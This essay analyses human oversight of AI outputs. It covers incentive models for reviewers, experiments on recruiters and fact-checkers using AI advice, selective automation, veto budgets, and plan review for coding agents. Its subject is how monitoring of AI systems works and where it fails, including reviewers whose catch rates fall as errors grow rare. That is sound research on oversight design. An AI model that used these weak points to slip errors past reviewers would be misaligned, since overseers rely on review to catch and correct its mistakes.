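Suppose that checking an output costs an overseer a dollar's worth of effort. The organization can't see whether anyone has checked, so it pays a bonus whenever the final result is right. An overseer who approves everything unread still gets the bonus whenever the AI is right. Checking earns extra only if the AI has erred and the overseer catches it, which has a probability of p·h. If a check costs c and the bonus is w, the overseer has a reason to check only if

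w ≥ c/(p·h)

The table assumes that an overseer who checks catches 80 percent of errors, never blocks a correct output, and always reaches the right result after catching an error.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed for each correct result | Cost of an error above which the bonus is worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | about $150 |
| 1% | $125 | about $15,600 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | about $1.56 million |

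At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a check prevents an error 8 times in 10,000, so spending a dollar on it is worthwhile if an error costs more than $1,250. But the organization pays the bonus of about $1,250 on nearly every output, including the 999 in 1,000 that the AI would have got right anyway. An error therefore has to cost about $1.56 million before paying the bonus is better than having no overseer. If an error costs $100,000, careful checking is worthwhile, but motivating it with this bonus costs the organization more than it saves.

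If checking also leads the overseer to veto 1 in 1,000 correct outputs, then at this error rate it spoils slightly more results than it saves. In that case, no bonus for correct results, however large, would give the overseer a reason to check.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox, in a 2025 paper of that name. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes their result as showing that the payment needed to stop people from free-riding on the AI is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, as in the table. Bastani and Cachon also ask how a profit-seeking firm would respond. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the firm may put off adopting the AI, use it without an overseer and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Any of these choices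 might be rational for the firm even if a careful overseer working with the best AI would get the best results.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar effect in a model of investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the worker can demand more pay for making an effort.

A small difference in how many errors people would catch can also determine whether they have a reason to check. At an error rate of 1 percent and a bonus of $125, somebody who would catch 81 percent of errors has a reason to check, but somebody who would catch 79 percent does not. Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find such abrupt changes in a more general model of workers who decide how much to delegate to an AI and how much to verify.

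### Can a cleverer payment rule help?

Yin and colleagues let the overseer choose how hard to look. Each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last and catches less. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, expected pay must grow at least as fast as 1/p. Spot checks on a random sample don't avoid this, because an overseer who does nothing will still be right on nearly all of the sample. More complicated rules based on correct results can do better, but for an overseer who cares only about average pay, expected pay must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, so it has no upper limit as the AI approaches perfection.

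This second result is less discouraging than it sounds. When the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 percent, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The proof also requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. An organization that knows its AI errs on 0.1 percent of outputs could instead pay the overseer a bonus for each perfect batch. In a batch of 1,000, all the results will be right 37 percent of the time if the overseer checks nothing and 82 percent if the overseer checks everything. A bonus of about $2,200 would therefore justify $1,000 of checking, and it comes to $2.20 per output instead of $1,250.

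Few people would want to work on those terms, since a careful overseer would lose the whole bonus on almost one batch in five. Somebody would also have to find out whether any of the 1,000 results was wrong. Still, the example suggests that the enormous bonuses come largely from paying for each result separately.

Yin and colleagues also rule out negative payments. If the organization could fine the overseer $1,250 for each wrong result, a careful overseer would lose only 25 cents per output on average, so a flat payment of $1.25 would cover both the fines and the effort. But few employees would accept a job in which one missed error cost them $1,250. Yin and colleagues propose paying overseers for catching planted errors, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the AI itself errs.

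### An AI that fails in predictable places

According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon's firm benefits from an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people who can tell when the AI is likely to fail can check only those cases.

Suppose one AI errs on 1 percent of its outputs, and nothing distinguishes those outputs from the rest. Somebody has to check every output, for a bonus of $125 each. A second AI errs twice as often, but all its errors fall within a recognizable 5 percent of outputs, such as commands that touch one old database. It gets 40 percent of those wrong, so a bonus of about $3 is enough to have them checked, and nobody needs to check the rest. After review, 0.4 percent of its results are wrong. Full review would reduce the first AI's errors to 0.2 percent, but if the organization can't afford that, 1 percent of its results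 will be wrong.

In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes a "third skill" beyond reviewing the AI's work and fixing it, which is knowing when to let the AI take a task. A radiologist who knows which conditions the AI reads well can leave those to it and concentrate on the others.

People may be wrong about where an AI fails, however. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that they rely too much on what humans find easy or hard when they predict this. AI systems of that period could discuss difficult subjects but sometimes miscounted the r's in "strawberry". An overseer who checked only the outputs that looked difficult would have missed such errors. The overseer, and not just somebody who has studied the AI's test results, therefore has to be able to predict its weak spots.

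### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The contracting models describe what a calculating overseer would do. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard Business School, tested how people actually respond to better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 résumés each and decide which applicants were good enough at math to interview for a software job. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

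Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, or the correct answers presented as an AI's advice. He told recruiters roughly how accurate their AI was. They judged 4 résumés alone and then 8 with the AI's help, learning each time whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback, and the results below come from those. The results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures are approximate because they come from regressions that adjust for differences between recruiters.

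| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that people with very good AI "fall asleep at the wheel", and that a firm may get better results from a worse AI. The difference in time is large and statistically clear, although recruiters with the weaker AI did not open significantly more sections of each résumé. The difference in accuracy is much less certain, because the gap between 75 and 74 percent could easily be chance. On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, those with the weaker AI did better, but only at borderline significance.

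The time recruiters spent on each résumé also doesn't fit the idea of falling asleep very well. Those with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI. So did those who knew their AI was right more than 99 percent of the time, although they could have earned nearly the full bonus by copying it. It looks more like the weaker AI made people unusually careful than like the better one made them careless. This is also evidence against the strictest reading of the contracting paradox, at least for an hour-long job.

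In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economic blogger Jason Collins (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same experiment. The better AI alone would have been right 85 percent of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right about 74 percent of the time, so their overrides lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. With the weaker AI, good and bad overrides roughly canceled out. The firm would have done best to use the better AI and remove the recruiters, so Collins thinks the problem was that they deferred to the AI too little. Dell'Acqua mainly compares groups of recruiters with one another, which leaves out the option of removing them.

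Collins also doubts that recruiters were reacting to accuracy. Their instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" rather than "well" and had made "a few" mistakes rather than "some". Nobody can tell which of these differences mattered, but Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect. If the wording was responsible, a firm might keep people alert by describing a good AI more cautiously, without making it any worse. He expects the difference in recruiters' accuracy to disappear in a replication but is more optimistic about the difference in the time they spent. Recruiters could see the AI's real performance in the practice rounds, which partly addresses his doubts, but in eight résumés the better AI would typically make one error and the weaker one two.

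Dell'Acqua's theory also assumes that an overseer who makes the effort always finds the right answer, which wasn't true of these recruiters. Under that assumption, a useless AI leads to perfect decisions because the overseer checks everything, and errors appear only once the AI is good enough for the overseer to start trusting it. Dell'Acqua says the central trade-off would survive in a more realistic model. But people who are right 72 percent of the time on their own can easily make decisions worse by working harder when the AI is right 85 percent of the time.

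People who spend less effort on each output can still achieve more overall. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects. In this model, a better AI always raises total performance if the worker judges its ability correctly, because the time saved goes into more projects. Performance can fall only if the worker overrates the AI. A worker who underrates it, as the recruiters did on Collins's figures, still benefits from improvements, but more slowly.

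### When the remaining errors are harder to see

If we treat the results as simple proportions, recruiters overrode roughly 95 percent of the weaker AI's errors (their catch rate) and 31 percent of its correct recommendations (their false-veto rate). For the better AI, the rates were roughly 52 and 22 percent.

A catch rate of 95 percent is surprisingly high for people who are right only 72 percent of the time by themselves, possibly because many of the weaker AI's errors were easy to see. The two AIs were separate programs from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers tried to predict the same math scores. The better one was the most accurate program submitted, and the weaker one combined two average programs. If the better program mostly avoided the obvious errors, recruiters would have caught a smaller share of the remaining ones even with the same attention. The experiment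 can't separate this explanation from a drop in effort, and the rates are too rough to prove it.

An overseer can catch a much smaller share of errors as an AI becomes more accurate, if most of the remaining errors are subtle. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 80 of them are obvious. An overseer who catches 90 percent of obvious errors and 10 percent of subtle ones catches 74 in all. A new version makes only 10 errors, 8 of them subtle. At the same detection rates, the overseer now catches 26 percent of errors. A new version could also fix the subtle errors and keep making obvious ones, in which case the catch rate would rise.

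The problem is most serious when the AI is much better at the task than its overseer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in which generalist physicians and Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

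Like the radiologist in the earlier example, a physician who replaced the AI's diagnosis at every disagreement would end up with their own accuracy, which is 36 percent on the hard cases. In 100 such cases, the AI is wrong in 17. If the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the physician is right in about 6 of those 17, so overriding the AI only in those 6 would raise accuracy from 83 to 89 percent. But the physician would also be wrong in about 53 of the cases that the AI gets right. To raise accuracy at all, the physician would have to be more than about nine times as likely to insist on their own answer in one of the 6 cases as in one of the 53. For the emergency cases, the required ratio is about 4.5. The physician may be right in fewer than 6 of the 17 hard cases, since Berger and colleagues found that people tend to do worse on the cases an AI gets wrong.

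The physicians in Microsoft's study worked separately from the AI, so their scores don't measure how well they would oversee it. Recognizing a wrong diagnosis can be much easier than finding the right one, especially if the AI's proposal suggests a test that would confirm it or rule it out. A physician who scores 36 percent could still help if their veto leads to that test instead of to their own best guess. In a real clinic, the physician may also notice something about the patient that nobody has entered into the system.

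### Too few errors to learn from

An overseer who reviews 5,000 outputs will encounter about 500 errors if the AI errs on 10 percent of them, but only about 5 if it errs on 0.1 percent. At 200 reviews a day, the lower rate means about one error a week. If the overseer catches three of the five, they have three examples of what an error looks like after a month's work, and the other two errors may never be discovered.

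The organization learns just as little about the overseer. Even if it somehow found all five errors and saw that the overseer had caught three, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Measuring the rate to within 10 percentage points takes nearly 100 errors, or almost 100,000 reviews, and the developer may well have replaced the AI by then.

Ordinary error reports can also mislead, because institutions see only the errors that their reviewers detect (Naito, 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*). If reviewers grow careless and their catch rate halves, the number of reported errors halves too, just as it would if the AI made half as many errors. A manager who sees the drop may decide that the AI needs less oversight.

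Wrong vetoes are also hard to learn from. An engineer who blocks a deletion usually won't find out whether it would have been harmless. Qi and Wang cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never discover whether it is better than they are, partly because their choices about what to verify bias the evidence they see.

Better AI can also increase reviewers' work. If an AI errs a tenth as often and an organization uses it ten times as much, the number of errors stays the same, but reviewers must search ten times as many outputs to find them. Even well-motivated reviewers then have less time for each output. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and approve more, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. His argument applies mainly where anyone can submit work, as in patent offices and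 courts. A hospital with a steady number of patients can keep up more easily.

### Losing the skill that a veto needs

People who leave most of the work to an AI may get worse at doing it themselves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before the doctors used AI routinely, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of unassisted colonoscopies. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent.

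A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. Singh and colleagues also cite research on other kinds of work with similar results. High-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but once they lost it, they scored below classmates who had never had one. Programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library became worse at reading and debugging code unaided.

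These studies compare people who have used AI with people who haven't. They don't compare users of more and less accurate AI, so the claim that skills fade faster as AI improves rests mainly on theory. The colonoscopy study measured how well doctors find adenomas themselves, not how well they notice ones the AI has missed.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a simple model of why accuracy might matter. People learn when they deal with a case on which the AI fails, and their skill erodes when they leave cases to the AI. If the AI fails on a share π of cases, φ is the rate of learning from failures and γ is the rate of erosion, then the smallest share of cases that people must work on to keep their skill is

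γ/(φπ + γ)

As the AI's failures become rarer, the share of vetoes that overrule a correct output rises toward 100 percent. For radiology, *The Institutional Window* puts this share above 90 percent, which would cancel much of the benefit of having the AI.

That conclusion depends heavily on whether people also learn from checking correct outputs. For illustration, the table assumes that φ is ten times γ.

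| AI's failure rate | Only failures teach | Checking a correct output teaches a tenth as much | Checking a correct output teaches as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 34% | 9% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% | 9% |

*The Institutional Window* rightly says that the paradox remains unless a correct output teaches exactly as much as a failure. But if a correct output teaches even a tenth as much, the required share levels off at about half, however accurate the AI becomes.

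*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) accepts that people may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one known to err, but predicts that this happens only because they check the accurate one less. If they receive correct feedback, a genuine check should teach them the same amount whatever prompted it. If so, an organization could preserve skill by having people work through cases properly, without waiting for the AI to fail.

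Firms may not want to keep workers involved, because in the model of Singh and colleagues, involving a worker who is less productive than the AI lowers output today. The firm benefits if the AI later fails and the firm needs the worker's skill, or if workers who can change jobs prefer an employer that builds their skills. A more reliable AI fails less often, so the firm needs the worker's skill less often. An AI that hardly ever fails also gives workers less to learn from, so a firm may involve its workers most when the AI is moderately reliable.

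Lost skill can also make a correct veto less useful. If a doctor makes the decision after a veto, the value of the veto depends on how well that doctor can judge the case without the AI. A doctor who still recognizes the AI's mistakes but can no longer make the diagnosis alone will gain little by blocking them.

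## Choosing which outputs a human may veto

People add little by reviewing outputs that an AI almost always gets right, and they may make some of them worse. An organization can instead use selective automation, where the AI decides the cases it is confident about and the rest go to people. The organization then has to choose how confident the AI must be for its answer to skip review. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) derives a rule for this choice and tests it in a fact-checking experiment. The August 2026 version also applies the rule to a much newer AI model.

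### When to leave a case to the AI

Suppose an AI checks statements and gives each one a probability, x, of being true. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the statements are true, so that 80 percent of the statements with an x of 0.8 are true. An AI that decides alone should answer "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. If its probabilities are calibrated, it will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which is 90 percent at an x of 0.9 or 0.1.

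Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x, the AI's estimated probability that the statement is true. The person can also draw on their own knowledge or look the statement up. If the aim is to classify as many statements correctly as possible, the AI should decide wherever V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), and a person should decide everywhere else.

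This is the earlier break-even condition, applied separately at each level of confidence. In a yes-or-no task, vetoing the AI's answer amounts to choosing the other one. At a given x, the AI's error rate is p = 1 − max(x, 1 − x). The person ends up right by keeping a correct answer or reversing a wrong one, so

V(x) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p·h

This is larger than the AI's own accuracy, 1 − p, only if p·h > (1 − p)·f. With equal stakes and no review cost, a veto improves outcomes only under this condition. But h and f now describe how people respond at one level of confidence, so the same person may be worth consulting at an x of 0.5 and not at 0.9.

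Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI on average, because they could copy its answer whenever they had nothing better. Selective automation can therefore raise accuracy only if people make mistakes when they combine the AI's evidence with their own.

Agarwal and colleagues also assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or how the system selected the case. If so, researchers can measure V(x) once and predict the results of untried policies.

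### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements online. The statements came from a database of nearly 42,000 claims based on Wikipedia, about 65 percent of them true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and higher accuracy gave them a better chance of winning another $20. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities against the known answers.

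The AI alone would have got 73.3 percent of the statements right, and people who saw its probabilities got 73.5 percent. These similar totals conceal large differences between confident and uncertain cases:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the probability are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

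People did worse than the AI on statements to which it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and let people decide the rest.

In September 2024, each of 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of several policies. The last column shows the average time over all statements, including those that no person saw.

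| Who decides | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI advice | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with AI advice | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI | 73.3% | none |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without advice | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with advice | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Selective automation with advice outperformed people who had advice by 2.6 points and the AI alone by 1.6 points, and neither difference is likely to be chance. The advice added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People saw it only when the AI was unsure, so it gave them little information. Advice helped when people had to decide everything, and a simplified version that showed only one of three probabilities worked as well as the exact figures.

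Selective automation also more than halved the human work. Even so, people spent about 20 minutes for each right answer they added to the AI's total, so the policy is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than that time. The policy also helps keep reviewers alert, because the errors they were looking for were not rare. The AI alone would have been wrong on at least 31 percent of the statements that reached them.

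The first stage predicted every policy's accuracy to within 1.6 points. The largest error was for people without advice, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people. The cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 are specific to these participants and this task. Professional fact-checkers would probably be worth consulting over a wider range, and an organization would have to measure V(x) for its own staff.

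### Too much faith in their own evidence

Participants could have matched the AI on confident cases by copying it. To find out why they didn't, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to the AI's probability and to their own evidence in their final judgments. They inferred people's own evidence from judgments made without advice. People gave the AI's probability about the right weight but gave their own evidence far too much. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their slight underweighting of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

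In a simplified version of the estimates, people raise the odds from their own evidence to the power 1.6 and the odds from the AI to the power 0.8. With independent evidence, both powers should be 1. Suppose true and false are equally likely at first, a person's own search favors "true" by 3 to 1, and the AI's evidence favors "false" by 4 to 1. Together, the evidence favors "false" by 4 to 3. But the person counts their own evidence as about 5.8 to 1 and the AI's as about 3 to 1, so they answer "true" with odds of nearly 2 to 1.

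Participants' most confident judgments were often wrong. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true.

The radiologists in the earlier experiment by two of the same researchers made the opposite mistake. In the same simplified model, their powers were 0.87 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. If so, amateurs would gain more from learning how often they are wrong when they feel sure than from being told to trust the AI more.

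Inattention explains little of the loss. People spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 0.5, but seeing the AI's probabilities barely reduced the quality of their own evidence overall. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating the AI's confidence to make people follow it would raise accuracy to 74.7 percent if people took the exaggerated figures at face value, but that accuracy would fall to 73.3 percent, slightly below the level with honest advice, once people learned to discount them.

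### The same people with a much better AI

Because V(x) describes people and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the results with a better model without running another experiment. They gave 5,000 of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and combined its probabilities with the V(x) from 2024. The GPT-4o figures differ slightly from those above because they come from only these 5,000 statements.

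| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything, with advice | Best policy | Share of cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With web search, people are still predicted to do better than Sol on 13.9 percent of statements. But Sol is seldom completely unsure, and most of these cases lie near the cut-offs, where people are only slightly better. Accuracy is therefore only about 0.4 percentage points higher than with full automation, a gain Agarwal and colleagues call negligible. In 1,000 statements, people would review 139 and add about 4 right answers, each of which would take nearly half an hour of work.

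Giving people a veto over every output, so that they decide every case, would have raised accuracy by 0.8 points with GPT-4o but now lowers it by 3.4 points with Sol.

These predictions assume that people would treat a probability from Sol as they treated the same probability from GPT-4o. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Sol's accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4 percent, and some cases where people seem to have an advantage may have no clear answer.

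### Errors the AI makes with confidence

Selective automation requires calibrated confidence. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a fairly weak requirement, because anyone with enough past cases and known answers can correct an AI's probabilities and update them as conditions slowly change. That is reasonable for fact-checking, but calibration is harder when conditions change suddenly, when nobody learns the right answers, or when the output is a server command that may be wrong in many ways.

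The results also depend on the method of getting the probabilities. The researchers calculated GPT-4o's probabilities from the likelihoods it assigned to the words "true" and "false". When they asked it to state a probability instead, its accuracy fell from 73.3 to 67.5 percent, and the share of cases the rule would send to people fell from 45.5 to 33.2 percent.

But perfect calibration would not solve the problem of the broken leg, because it guarantees only that a group's average is right, and a broken leg is a fact about one member of the group. Suppose the sociologist's estimate for Professor X is 0.84, and 84 of every 100 people with the same recorded data go to the cinema. Professor X, in his hip cast, is one of the other 16. With the cut-offs from the fact-checking experiment, 0.84 is confident enough for automation, so nobody would ask the colleague who has seen the cast.

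The rule gives up these exceptions because, at a probability of 0.81, participants corrected some of the AI's errors but spoiled more of its right answers. If people had intervened only on evidence as clear as a cast, V(0.81) would have been above 0.81 and the rule would have sent them those cases. V(x) averages over all the reasons people disagree with the AI, so many poor reasons can outweigh a few excellent ones.

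An organization could measure V(x) separately for cases with some special feature, as Agarwal and colleagues allow, but only if the system records that feature. It could then give the AI the same information. People who know unrecorded facts need a way to object without waiting for the system to consult them. For example, an engineer who receives a preservation order could immediately add the folder to a protected list, even if the agent would have been too confident about the deletion to ask.

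The experiment also counted every mistake equally. When some mistakes matter more than others, an organization should instead apply the earlier value formula at each confidence level. Even a command that is 99 percent likely to be right may then need review.

### Advice aimed at people's mistakes

Another approach lets people overrule the AI on any case but changes when it gives advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) start from the fact that people follow some recommendations and ignore others. Advice therefore helps only if it improves the decisions it changes, so the most accurate recommendation is not always the most useful.

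They tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants, who each made a hiring decision on each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had access only to the applicant's personality type, labeled A to E. Every engineering applicant was good, as were 60 percent of sales applicants and 40 percent of communications applicants. Either the job or the personality type alone was enough to get 76 percent of decisions right.

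| Advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess for every applicant | 76.2% |
| Best guess, but silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Best guess for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| Best guess for sales and communications, but silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

The two highest scores are too close to distinguish statistically, but all three specially designed algorithms beat both unaided people and the best possible algorithm alone.

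The winning algorithm left engineers out when calculating its advice, because participants already knew to hire them. Most type E applicants were good, but only because of the engineers among them, so the algorithm advised against hiring anyone of that type. Following this advice blindly would have led to more mistakes than following the ordinary best guess. Participants mostly overrode the advice for engineers, as the design intended, and followed it more often for the others.

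The job title in this game resembles a broken leg because it was clear, decisive for engineers, and unavailable to the algorithm, although engineering applicants were not rare. Participants could therefore override well, unlike most of the overseers in the bail and forecasting studies.

According to Wharton Human AI Research, Moehring has argued that in radiology, a slightly weaker AI that relies on information the doctor lacks may produce better decisions than a stronger one, because the doctor can't count the same evidence twice.

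McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what their participants knew, which an employer would not. For more realistic cases, they propose a rule learned from past decisions that people made without advice. It recommends the opposite of what people chose only where that would help on average, and otherwise gives no recommendation.

How many mistakes justify a recommendation depends on how selectively people follow advice. Suppose both kinds of error are equally costly, a share m of people's decisions in some group are mistakes, and people are κ times as likely to accept a correction when they are wrong as when they are right. Advice to reverse the decision then fixes errors in proportion to κ·m and creates them in proportion to 1 − m, so it helps if

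m > 1/(1 + κ)

If people follow advice indiscriminately (κ = 1), the algorithm should give advice only when more than half of their decisions are wrong. If they are twice as likely to accept a correction they need as one they don't, the threshold falls to one third.

This rule requires strong assumptions. Somebody has to know what would have happened under both decisions, although an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The algorithm's presence must not make people's own decisions worse. κ also has to come from another source, because data on unaided decisions don't show how people respond to advice. Applied to the figures for unaided participants in the hiring game, the rule recommends hiring type E unless κ is above about 4, which is the opposite of the winning advice. An organization can avoid guessing κ by trying several kinds of advice at random and keeping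 whichever works best for each kind of case.

People also have to understand the advice. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the benefits were clear only among the rest.

### Limiting vetoes by direction, skill or number

Selective automation raises p, the error rate among the outputs people review. An organization can also try to improve the other terms in the value formula, for example by preventing the kinds of vetoes that are most often mistaken.

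One option is to allow vetoes in only one direction. The best evidence comes from the sales planners, whose downward changes were much more accurate than their upward ones. But the estimate that a downward-only rule would have helped assumes that planners would still have made the same downward changes. Planners who could no longer raise forecasts themselves might have lobbied for the software to produce higher ones.

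Such limits also change which cases people see. Agarwal and colleagues consider an untested policy under which the AI alone decides that a statement is true when the probability that it is true is above 0.58, and people judge the rest without advice. They predict that people would get 65.3 percent of the rest right. An estimate based on how people judged the same statements when they were mixed with all the others is lower, at 61.2 percent, because it ignores that people who know the policy will expect fewer true statements.

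A one-directional veto misses every genuine exception in the other direction. If people could only lower the sociologist's estimates, they could correct the estimate for Professor X, who is in a cast, but not the one for a colleague who hates films but has agreed to see one for a friend's birthday.

Another option is to give veto rights only to people who have shown skill. Agarwal and colleagues divided their participants by performance on the first half of the statements and measured V(x) for each group on the second half. Separate cut-offs for the two groups would have improved accuracy by only about 0.3 points under selective automation with advice, because the common cut-offs were already close to the best ones for both.

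The choice of reviewer mattered more. With the common cut-offs, the predicted accuracy was 76.5 percent if the stronger group handled the uncertain statements and 74.0 percent if the weaker group did. An organization with enough good reviewers should therefore send the uncertain cases to them. But even with the weaker group, accuracy was slightly higher than with the AI alone, so excluding that group would make sense only if no better reviewers were available and their time cost more than the extra accuracy was worth.

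Measuring skill takes many cases with known outcomes, and even the bail study could not identify the best individual judges. Average skill is also a poor guide to who will notice a broken leg, because a new employee with a bad record may be the only person who has read the lawyers' email.

A third option is to limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can depart from a standard recommendation at most K times in T cases. The caseworker sees how much an override would gain in the current case and must decide whether to use one now or save it. The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least the expected value of saving the override for later. This threshold depends on how many cases and overrides remain.

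Suppose a caseworker has one override to use across two cases. The caseworker should save it for the second case if the first offers a smaller gain than the second offers on average. If half of all cases offer a gain of 1 and the rest offer nothing, the average is 0.5, so the caseworker should take a gain of 1 in the first case. Now suppose that 1 case in 100 offers a gain of 100, 49 offer a gain of 1, and 50 offer nothing. The average is 1.49, so the caseworker should pass up a gain of 1 in the first case. People should therefore save their overrides when a few cases offer much larger gains than the rest. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the rate of overriding depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size.

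The model assumes that the caseworker knows the true gain, which many overseers can't judge. Pokharel and colleagues leave uncertain gains to future work, but the earlier example suggests that a veto budget could still help. In that example, the AI errs 5 percent of the time, and the overseer catches 60 percent of the errors but also blocks 10 percent of the correct outputs. Over 1,000 outputs, the overseer makes 30 good vetoes and 95 bad ones, for a net loss of 65. A budget of 10 vetoes would cut the loss to about 5 if the overseer used them on the first 10 outputs they would have blocked anyway. Saving them for the 10 most suspicious outputs would produce a small gain of about 3.

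The budget would still let through more than 40 of the 50 errors. It could also run out just before a genuine exception arrives, or during an unusual week when the AI fails repeatedly. Requiring a colleague's approval for further vetoes, rather than forbidding them, would reduce that risk.

There is no direct evidence that budgets improve decisions. Pokharel and colleagues examined homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. They inferred a standard policy from the caseworkers' decisions and counted departures from it. Caseworkers moved fewer households down to emergency shelter when places in transitional housing had recently opened, and they departed from the standard policy more often on Mondays. These patterns are consistent with caseworkers rationing their discretion, but staffing and the mix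 of cases could also explain the Monday pattern. Nobody had imposed a budget, and the study didn't measure whether the departures helped.

### Reviewing plans or irreversible actions

An organization that uses a coding agent can also have people review a whole plan, then let the agent carry it out without approval for each command. People seem more willing to engage with plans, since users of Claude Code reject them far more often than they reject single commands. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Reviewing plans therefore lets people veto the kind of decision they already make, where they are most likely to know something about what they want that the agent doesn't.

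Many users also stop approving each step as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people who have used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In those cases users were plausibly acting on private information, but an AI model classified the reasons and nobody checked whether the interruptions improved the results.

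Plan review misses errors in execution. A plan to "delete old logs to free up space" may be sensible, and a user could approve it without learning that one of the folders contains a link to the live customer database. The user can interrupt such a mistake only if they are watching and the command runs long enough for them to stop it.

Reserving review for irreversible actions would deal with some of these cases. Anthropic examined nearly a million single actions by agents that its customers had built, and judged that only 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would interrupt its user about 4 times, so the user could examine each request properly. Review is also most useful for irreversible actions, because people can often repair a reversible mistake after they notice it.

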